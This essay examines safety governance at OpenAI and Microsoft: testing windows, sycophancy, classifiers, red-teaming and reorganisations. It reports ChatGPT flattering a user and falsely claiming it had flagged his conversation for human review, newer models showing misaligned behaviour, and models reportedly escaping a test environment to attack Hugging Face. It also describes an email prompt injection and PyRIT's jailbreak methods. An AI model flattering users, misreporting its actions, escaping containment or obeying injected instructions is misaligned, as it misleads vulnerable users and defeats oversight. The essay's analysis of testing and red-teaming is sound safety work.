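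A test for sycophancy would have helped, and it was feasible. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. But a test might not have stopped HH without a rule for acting on the result. OpenAI already tested for deception and mostly used the results to track progress. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it would have had one bad score to weigh against several good ones. The return to GG suggests that other strengths could have outweighed a bad score, because OpenAI kept that version partly for its mathematical ability, even though its chief executive also found it too sycophantic. However, OpenAI was choosing in an emergency, and the most recent version known to work was an obvious choice.

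It is still unclear who decided to launch the update. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what score a model needed to pass. By then, the company had reportedly also cut back its safety testing.

### The promise to block on judgement

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to change its reviews. It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks.

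This goes further than Google's error budgets, because it doesn't depend on a count. It is also harder to enforce, since outsiders can't see whether OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about a model, or how much unease would make the company delay a release. Georgetown Law pointed out in July that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged any independent check.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 showed less sycophancy and less unhealthy emotional reliance. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard safety tests for future models would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

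OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, a supplement to the safety document published with the model, gives scores for two versions of GPT-5. The 15 August version gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the test conversations about emotional reliance and 27.3% of those about mental health. The 3 October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI created both test sets for the October update, so the August version went into use without being tested on either, more than three months after the promise.

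The improvement is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest. OpenAI chose difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. If it picked conversations that had gone badly with the August version, almost any new version would have done better on them. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller gain, though against a different model. They agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases, which suggests how hard it is to base a launch decision on expert judgement.

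By October, OpenAI was measuring some of the behaviour it had neglected in April, and had added the tests to its standard safety checks, which included its blocking evaluations. But the October announcement doesn't set a pass mark or explain what would happen to a model that did badly. It also doesn't describe any launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers were unhappy with a model that users liked, which would be the clearest sign that the company had kept its promise. Published scores for a model already in use can't show whether it did. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

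Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Classifiers that no product used

In its May account, OpenAI mentioned research on emotional reliance that had not yet become part of its launch process. Some of that research had already produced a working tool. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues) describes the EmoClassifiers, prompts that a language model uses to label emotional signals in conversations. The study was a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, but OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers.

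The first set has 25 classifiers in two tiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The related narrower ones run only if a broad one finds something, and they check, for example, whether the chatbot has used a pet name or the user prefers it to people. Most conversations contain little emotion, so this saves a lot of computation. The researchers made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them, so cost wasn't an obvious obstacle to wider use.

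Phang and colleagues ran a second set of 53 classifiers only on conversations from a 28-day trial with 981 participants. They thanked Joanne Jang, whom Georgetown Law identifies as OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, for discussion and feedback. So the team that judged ChatGPT's tone had at least some contact with people building tools to measure part of it.

Adler later tried the classifiers on ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. Over some 300 hours, Brooks had wrongly come to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He gave Adler permission to study the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering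 agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". Neither label is in the first set, so they presumably come from the second.

Those figures come from a single user, whom Adler chose because the outcome was already known, and Landymore doesn't give the number of messages behind them. There is also no comparison with ordinary conversations. If the classifiers found unwavering agreement in 60% of the messages in a typical chat about holiday plans, 85% would be much less striking. Phang and colleagues recommended using the classifiers to describe patterns of use, not to judge individual exchanges precisely. A share of all the messages to one user is closer to a pattern of use, but the test still can't show how many other users the classifiers would have flagged, or how many of those would have been fine.

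That would matter a great deal in a product. In most of the study, one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 200 would then mark about 5% of harmless conversations with ten messages, and 78% of those with 300. Wrong flags could also outnumber correct ones because the behavior is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Among 100,000 users, a detector that found 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 135 people correctly and 1,000 incorrectly. Suspending accounts on that basis would be unjustified, but suggesting a break or passing a sample of conversations to a specialist would do little harm when the detector was wrong.

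OpenAI had no such arrangement for Brooks. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the classifier signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm he had suffered, they sent advice on personalisation settings instead of referring him to the Trust & Safety team. ChatGPT had also generated assurances that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no means of doing.

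An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, with help from mental health experts, and that ChatGPT now encouraged breaks in long sessions. The statement Nolan quotes doesn't mention the classifiers, so it leaves open whether OpenAI was using them anywhere.

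A safety tool in this position gives its makers no leverage over a launch. Without the EmoClassifiers, HH would still have gone out on the same day in April. But because OpenAI had published the code, a former employee could apply the company's own measure to its product and tell journalists what he found. The research may also have influenced the product through OpenAI's October guidelines on emotional reliance, which build on what the company calls "prior work" in the area.

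OpenAI has also connected other detectors to ChatGPT. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI later added summaries of earlier warning signs, so that ChatGPT could take account of a risk that builds up over time. Before describing the feature, OpenAI tested whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and found no meaningful user preference either way. It was still measuring user preference, this time to check a safety feature, and it didn't have to choose between preference and safety.

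## Shorter testing windows and the merger of safety with research at OpenAI

OpenAI could release a model without running the EmoClassifiers, but it had publicly committed to testing its most advanced models for dangers such as help with bioweapons before release. Its Preparedness team, formed in 2023, was responsible for those tests. By Emerson's reasoning, the people waiting for the results depended on the team, so the team should have been able to insist on enough time. But according to staff and outside testers, the time for testing shrank from months to days.

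### One week for GPT-4o

The original GPT-4o was the first big model to go through the new procedure, in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

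OpenAI disputed the judgement more than the facts. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI hadn't cut corners and had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. She said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

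The representative said the team coped by starting dry runs a few weeks before the launch, so that testing could begin as soon as the model was ready. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the panel would have little time to study them. So the team used its money and the attention of senior people to meet the launch date. Employees complained about the short schedule, but nobody told the Post that the team had asked for a later launch.

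In April, the representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. As with Google's error budgets, both sides settled the consequence of a bad result in advance. The plan also made bad news much easier to act on, because the leaders could still have launched, only without some improvements to the model.

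The same plan meant that no test result, however bad, was supposed to change the release date. The team had gained a say over which model OpenAI released, but the company had a substitute ready if the team rejected GPT-4o. Nothing in the Post's report suggests that OpenAI had to use the plan, and most employees had expected GPT-4o to pass.

One rushed week with an expected result isn't much evidence of a habit. However, William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He was only one employee, but he left before the GPT-4o tests, so he was describing earlier work.

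### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing time had become shorter still. Eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, told the newspaper they had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had less than a week in some cases, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks that testers found.

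The comparison with GPT-4 probably makes the decline in testing time look steeper than it was. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and testers had to work out what to look for. Some of the six months may well have been spent designing tests and fixing the model. By 2025, a new release might be an improved version of a model the same testers had examined a few months before.

Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A danger that takes skilled people two months to find is unlikely to turn up in a week unless someone has already written a test for it.

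OpenAI's defence relies on having such tests. It told the Financial Times that it used automated tools and tested models that were nearly final. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing weren't "very fair". OpenAI made the argument most fully a few days after the newspaper's report, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so testing had to speed up too. It had built a growing set of automated evaluations that could "keep up with this faster cadence", and experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

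This argument has considerable merit. Once someone has turned a known danger into a test, a computer can run it overnight on every version of a model, which no group of human testers could do. If the team also starts on a nearly final version, the last week before release is only part of the testing. The eight people were counting the days they had for their own testing, and the outside testers among them may have seen little of the automated work.

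Automated tests mostly find dangers that somebody has already thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed failures that its existing pre-release evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations could predict everything a model would do. This weakens the case for relying on a quick automated suite, but it doesn't show that a longer testing window would have caught the failures, since people found them by using the model for real work.

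Testing a nearly final version has a similar weakness, because researchers can still change the model afterwards. In the sycophancy episode, several changes that each looked harmless did damage when combined.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later studied Allan Brooks's transcripts, was glad to see the framework updated but pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of a model with extra training in a risky field such as bioengineering. These tests give a better idea of what a determined abuser could get out of the model. They require additional training and a second round of evaluation, so a company short of time has an obvious reason to drop them, though it is only a guess that this was OpenAI's reason.

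Some models may also avoid the full procedure. The day before the updated framework came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google's developers had escaped launch reviews by calling their launches incremental updates. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4.1, and a missing report doesn't mean that nobody tested the model. Still, a company gains more by deciding that a release doesn't need a required test when the test takes longer.

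### How a required test acquires a deadline

The reports are consistent with a mechanism in which a team would face a deadline because it is important. Some parts of this mechanism are well documented, and others are inferred.

OpenAI has made testing a standard part of each major release, and it publishes the results with its frontier models. This helps the safety team a great deal because the team no longer has to argue for testing, but it also means that testing gets a deadline.

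Releases then become more frequent. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2025 framework, and a senior executive repeated it in 2026, so nobody disputes it.

Testers now have to finish by a date that someone else has chosen. The Post documented this for GPT-4o. For later models, the evidence is the eight people's complaint that they had only days. That would fit with testers getting whatever time was left before launch, but the published accounts of the complaint don't explain who set the window or how.

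Finally, automation makes testing faster, and the company uses the time saved to release sooner instead of testing more deeply. The first claim is documented, since OpenAI says it built automated tests to keep up with its releases. The second is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published how many hours its staff spend on each model, or how many of those hours go to open-ended probing instead of the standard tests.

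A made-up example shows why those hours matter. Suppose a team has 240 person-days a year for testing and the company releases four models, so each model gets 60 days. The standard tests take 40 of them, which leaves 20 for probing, the work most likely to find a danger nobody has listed. The team then automates the standard tests, which cuts them to 10 days per model. If the company still releases four models a year, each gets 50 days of probing. If it releases sixteen, each gets only 15 days of testing, 5 of them for probing.

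The team still does 80 days of probing a year, as it did before it automated anything. Whether the models are less safe depends on how much they differ from one another. If all sixteen are small improvements, most of what testers learn about one will apply to the next, so their findings will accumulate over the 80 days. If one of them is a big jump, it gets 5 days of probing instead of the 20 it would once have had. And if a flaw takes two months to find, two or three more models will be released before anyone knows about it.

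The time saved would go to launching sooner, because the head of product can set a date for an earlier launch but nobody can promise that another month of testing will find anything. A team that tested the last model in one week, and told a newspaper that a week was enough, will also struggle to explain why the next model needs four.

Competition alone could have produced the same result. OpenAI was racing other companies, and it might have cut testing just as hard if the tests had been optional. In that case, the testers would probably have had even less than a week. Being needed brought the Preparedness team a budget, access to Murati and a fallback plan, but not more time. This may be because the launch required the tests to be finished by a certain day, but didn't require them to be thorough.

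### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported for Wired that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His interim replacement, Saachi Jain, had led safety teams at the company and would report to Glaese.

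Chen connected the change to the pace of releases. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles "have come down greatly in turn", which made its safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. He didn't say that testing had become less thorough, but he was describing the pressure that the eight testers had complained about a year earlier. His remedy was to move safety closer to research, and he didn't mention slowing releases.

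In a statement to Wired, Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The safety lead in the hypothetical launch was still struggling with the classifier nine days before release, when almost any fix would cause a delay. Four months earlier, when researchers were still choosing the training data, the lead could have asked them to leave out the most dangerous material on pathogens. That would have made the classifier's task easier without delaying the launch. If most safety problems are like this, taking part in research meetings is more useful to safety staff than being able to object at the end.

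Critics of the merger worry about problems that aren't solved early. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* summarises their argument that a safety team that answers to a research executive is less independent and will find it harder to hold up a launch. At Google, reliability engineers and developers each take a dispute up their own management chain, so whoever settles it hears from both. At OpenAI, a dispute between safety staff and researchers can now end with Glaese, who is responsible for both groups, and the executives above her may hear only what she decided. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the merger gives Glaese much real authority. She came to the job from alignment research, so she may use that authority in the safety teams' favour, but the arrangement depends heavily on who holds the post.

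The merger didn't change who has the formal right to stop a release. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a launch, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders decide.

The safety teams may also have had little independence to lose. *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* (Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that Sam Altman had already given up direct oversight of them to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. OpenAI compressed the GPT-4o tests in 2024, when Preparedness was a separate team with its own head. In the week of Chen's memo, it released GPT-5.6, although it said the model had shown more concerning forms of misaligned behaviour than earlier ones. So a separate safety organisation did not guarantee enough time for testing, or a delay when a model showed concerning behaviour.

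OpenAI had tried integrating safety with research before. Its superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, the company moved its researchers into the wider research division. Holmes wrote at the time that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it seemed to put more power directly under Altman. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, who had led that team, left the company the same week as Chen's memo.

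Gizmodo listed most of the departures but found no direct evidence that OpenAI had pushed Heidecke out, or reorganised his teams, to release products faster. The generous explanation is that the industry is young and companies are still working out where safety work belongs in the process. That could be right, but it would be easier to believe if some of the changes had moved towards more separation between safety and research.

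### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the change streamlining. The company was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

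TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this account and then had to add OpenAI's denial at the top. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

The two accounts largely agree about what OpenAI did, and in both, different people are responsible for different dangers. They disagree about whether those people still amount to a team. The Preparedness team survives in the sense that its members share a boss, Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. But it seems to be gone as a group with its own head whose whole job is to judge catastrophic risk across every subject. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness.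 He now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't name a successor.

The end of July may not have been much of a turning point, because by 2026 the Preparedness team had been losing its separate identity for more than a year. Aleksander Mądry, who had led the team, moved to other work in July 2024. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down a few weeks before a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that OpenAI had already spread its preparedness work across several teams and consolidated the governance of it under the Safety Advisory Group. The newspaper and the company may be describing the last stage of this change in different words.

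The power to delay a launch depends partly on who combines the findings. Someone responsible only for biology can report that a model can provide too much information about pathogens, but it takes someone with a wider view to argue that a worrying biology result, a poor cyber result and a shortage of testing time together justify a delay. Since 2025 that has been the job of the Safety Advisory Group. Its chair at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, also left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, but chairs served one-year terms, so she may already have handed over the role.

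TNW also made a serious argument for the opposite view, that a central risk team can end up collecting a company's warnings while the engineers who could act on them work elsewhere. For this reason, many security departments have moved their analysts into the teams that build the systems.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Counting delays wouldn't settle whether Chen or his critics are right. If integration works, fewer launches will slip at the last minute because safety staff will catch problems during training. Fewer will also slip if the critics are right, because nobody will be in a position to hold them up.

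The readings do differ on what should happen after release. If Chen is right, fewer serious flaws should reach customers, because they will have been fixed earlier. If the critics are right, customers and outside researchers should keep finding flaws that a few more weeks of testing would have caught. Comparisons over time would be rough, since newer models are more capable and more people are trying to break them. Even so, the critics would have strong evidence if several flaws found after release turned out to be ones that safety staff had reported internally before launch.

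OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often its leaders have rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and how many days testers had with the exact version it released. If safety has an earlier role, as Chen claims, there should also be examples of it, such as a training run that researchers changed because of a safety objection. One dated example would be stronger evidence than the reporting lines. The pause in access to the long-running model is close to what he describes, but it probably came before the merger, because OpenAI published its account only ten days after news of the merger and the repairs must have taken some time.

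TNW suggested watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. That would test how open the company is, but not whether its safety staff can stop anything. When OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, it announced the pause but didn't say who had made the decision.

Outsiders may soon learn more about testing at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. They are to assess model behaviour and the quality of safeguards and monitoring, not the choice of launch dates. But the arrangement includes discussions with employees, who would know whether they had enough time for testing.

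OpenAI has also proposed doing some of the safety work earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards. OpenAI was still working out how to turn this into a rule. Dated documents would show whether a training run had ever waited for one, a kind of record that Chen's case lacks. But they would also give the safety teams another deadline set by someone else, so the pressure that shortened the tests could shorten the documents too.

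## Microsoft's AI Red Team: a testing service for product groups

Microsoft puts AI into far more products than any single group of experts could examine, so its central AI Red Team works as a service for the groups that build products such as the Copilot assistants. The team tries to break a product before release and reports the problems it finds. The product group fixes them, and other people review whether the product is ready.

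### What an operation involves

According to Microsoft, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 by bringing together cybersecurity experts, as is usual for a red team. Other researchers, led by Forough Poursabzi, were studying whether generative AI could do harm through flaws that its developers had overlooked. The Red Team now covers both security and harms of this kind. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The paper has 26 authors, which is a rough guide to the team's size, though some may work elsewhere in the company.

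In each operation, the testers identify possible harms by asking what the product can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause them. The same language model poses little danger as a creative writing assistant but much more when it summarises patients' records. The testers also leave out attacks that can't work. For example, a small model that doesn't understand base64, a way of encoding text, won't follow malicious instructions hidden in it.

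Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show the reader a malicious link. For the product group, the testers' account of the attack is much like a detailed bug report. It describes the attacker, the techniques, the steps needed to repeat the attack, the weakness that made it possible and the damage that could follow.

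Some findings are easy to act on. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could reach Microsoft's internal systems with a specially made file. The product group installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network.

Other findings are easier to dispute. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team ran prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", 50 times each and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that a single harmful answer doesn't show how often the model would repeat it, why it happened or whether everyone would call it harmful. Repeating the prompt 50 times helps only with the first question. A product manager who doesn't want to change anything can still argue about the other two, much as OpenAI's managers could discount testers' feeling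 that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was off.

### Who gets tested and who approves

Microsoft (2023) committed to using red-teamers independent of the product teams for high-risk systems, a practice it borrowed from financial services. In August 2023, it made the commitment firmer, announcing that all high-risk AI systems would go through independent red-teaming before deployment. It then told the British government that it was setting up processes for its AI Red Team to test every generative AI product it classed as high risk. Microsoft's own rule therefore makes red-teaming compulsory for these products, but the rule doesn't specify a result that would stop a release.

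Microsoft reviews and red-teams some products regardless of their intended use. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service, and every release of its small Phi models, among the products covered.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for the Red Team's operations and two kinds of review by other staff. The 2024 count of operations comes from DIGIT, which took it from the previous year's report.

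| Work | Who does it | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team operations | The central team of attackers | 67 in 2024, more than 100 in 2025 |
| Reviews of generative AI releases | Governance teams and responsible AI experts | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use reviews, for products that could cause serious injury, restrict people's rights or affect their life chances | Mainly the Office of Responsible AI, with the product group | More than 450 in the same twelve months |

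If operations still cover slightly more than one product on average, as in the team's 2025 paper, the Red Team examines about one product for every twenty generative AI reviews. The ratio is rough because the periods overlap by only six months, and many of the 2,500 cases were probably small features that didn't need expert attackers.

Much therefore depends on how Microsoft sorts its products. Staff answer a short set of factual questions about a planned release, and software assigns it a risk level and a list of requirements. The group that wants to launch may well be the one answering, which would create the same temptation to play down a release as Google's launch reviews did. But Microsoft has added quality checks, and a factual question, such as whether the product can send emails by itself, is harder to fudge than a judgement about how risky the product is.

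Approval is separate from red teaming. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central process in which responsible AI experts review the steps a product team has taken to find, measure and reduce risks. Red-team findings can reach these reviewers as well as the product group, since Microsoft has been building internal software that shows adversarial test results to product, governance and leadership teams.

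It is much less clear who can approve a launch while a finding is unresolved. Microsoft aims to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", so it must sometimes release products with known flaws. Before releasing MAI-Image-2, an image generator, staff reviewed more than 2,000 of its images and found a very small number that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low and launched the model. Microsoft's account of the launch doesn't include who made that judgement. For harder cases, Microsoft told the British government that its governance structure lets it "convene leadership to make tough calls", and the company's president and chief technology officer co-chair its Responsible AI Council. This suggests that senior executives settle serious disputes. None of these accounts describes the Red Team as having a veto.

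Even a formal right of approval can fail, as it did with GPT-4. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models above a certain capability before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved the model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, recounted in a letter to Sam Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed course after a former OpenAI employee reported it and journalists pursued the story. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, adds that Altman hadn't told OpenAI's directors about the test, and had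 told them that the board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Microsoft could run the test without the board's approval because it already had the model.

### A queue for scarce experts

A small team that many groups need will sooner or later have a queue, and queues grow faster than demand. Suppose that a team can complete *c* operations a year and receives *r* requests. In the simplest queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and operations vary in length, the average wait before an operation starts is

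wait in years = r / (c × (c − r))

In a hypothetical case where the team can complete 100 operations, product groups wait about two weeks if it receives 80 requests and about ten weeks if it receives 95. A service that everyone finds tolerable can therefore become the main obstacle to a launch within a year, even though demand has grown by less than a fifth.

The scarcity of testing slots gives the team some influence. Someone has to decide which products are tested first, and the testers decide which dangers to look for in each operation. A product group that gets one slot before launch also has a reason to fix obvious flaws beforehand, so that the testers don't spend their time on problems its own engineers could have found.

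The team's influence over future tests may last longer. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming, which looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet, from benchmarking, in which other Microsoft teams run fixed sets of questions. In one operation, red-teamers persuaded a model to take part in a scam, then connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim in a natural voice. Other teams can turn such a finding into a benchmark and use it on later products that the Red Team never sees. OpenAI lacked this step from finding to benchmark when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025.

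The Red Team has little leverage over the launch, because it has nothing left to withhold once it has delivered its findings. Before that point, its leverage comes from the rule that high-risk products need a test, but a product group stuck in the queue could ask for someone else to run the test. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general red-teaming and risk assessment, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Microsoft presents these organisations as extra capacity, but they are also an alternative source of testing in Emerson's sense.

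### PyRIT and testing without the team

The Red Team has made part of its own work easy to replace. As products multiplied, its members could no longer test everything by hand, so they wrote PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and released it as open-source software in 2024. Anyone can use it, including Microsoft's product groups and competitors.

A tester using PyRIT starts with a goal, such as getting a chatbot to produce hate speech. PyRIT supplies prompts that might achieve it and can rewrite them, for example in an unusual encoding. It sends them to the chatbot as single messages or as a conversation in which later messages build on earlier ones. Another language model can write new variations and score the answers. The tester can repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it succeeds.

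Crozier's maintenance workers protected their power by hiding the machine plans. The Red Team published its tool, so by his reasoning it should lose power as more of its work becomes routine. Product groups at Microsoft already do a lot of their own testing. After launching its first image generator, the Microsoft AI group built a safety evaluation platform for its own products, then used it alongside the central tests for MAI-Image-2. SecurityBrief reports that Microsoft also offers developers an AI Red Teaming Agent that helps them identify and assess risks.

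This is probably better for safety overall. If the central team can reach only about one product in twenty, an average test of each of the other nineteen may prevent more harm than an excellent test of one more. But the product group now chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and the passing score, all with a launch date in mind. It also gets the results first. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, some of the Red Team's real authority moves to the group whose product is being tested, because reviewers who can't repeat the work will tend to accept that group's figures.

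Those figures may be less reliable than they look. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can score simple matters well enough, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where the team has to ask specialists. Microsoft researchers have since found serious flaws in commonly used red-teaming metrics and in using one model to judge another, and warned that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. A clean automated report could therefore give a product group false confidence and help it persuade the reviewers.

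The Red Team keeps the work that is hardest to automate, such as inventing attacks on a whole system or recognising a new kind of harm. Judging by the brewery studies, this is the work that gives a team most power, so giving away the routine part may weaken the team less than Crozier's theory implies. The team's operations also rose by half in the year after its paper described the shift to automation. But the number of AI products was growing too, so the rise doesn't show that product groups still depend on the team as much as before. If releases doubled in that year, the number of operations per release would have fallen by a quarter.

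### Do the findings change launches?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature. It accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The survey predates most of Microsoft's operations and doesn't settle whether red-team findings delay releases, which is hard to study from outside because the reports and launch meetings are private.

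In Microsoft's examples, safety findings led to product changes. For Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage calendars, the Red Team worked with the Sensitive Uses team to identify the main dangers, including hidden instructions in web pages and documents. The developers then ran their own tests, and Cowork asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. For the first MAI image generator, a child safety review led the developers to make the filter stricter, although they knew it would block some harmless pictures. Both changes made the product slightly less convenient for the sake of safety. However, Microsoft chose these cases for a report about its own responsibility, and neither account mentions a delayed launch.

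Staged releases may explain part of this. Cowork went to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft says a limited release keeps exposure low while developers collect feedback and check that the safeguards work. The product group gets its announcement on time, and the safety staff get about three more months before most customers can use the product. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o also kept the launch date, but by changing the model instead of limiting who could use it first. If a red-teamer has an unresolved finding about mistakes or nuisances, they probably have a better chance of getting a smaller first audience than a later launch. But a few hundred early customers could be enough to do the harm if the finding concerns help with a weapon.

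## OpenAI's policy classifier: safety rules that can be changed without retraining

Microsoft's red-teamers have little influence over a launch once they have reported their findings. By contrast, the people who write a product's safety rules can keep changing its behaviour after release if the software that applies the rules is easy to update. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool of this kind called Safety Reasoner. It is a language model that reads a written policy and a message and decides whether the message breaks the policy. OpenAI also released two models that work the same way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for anyone to download.

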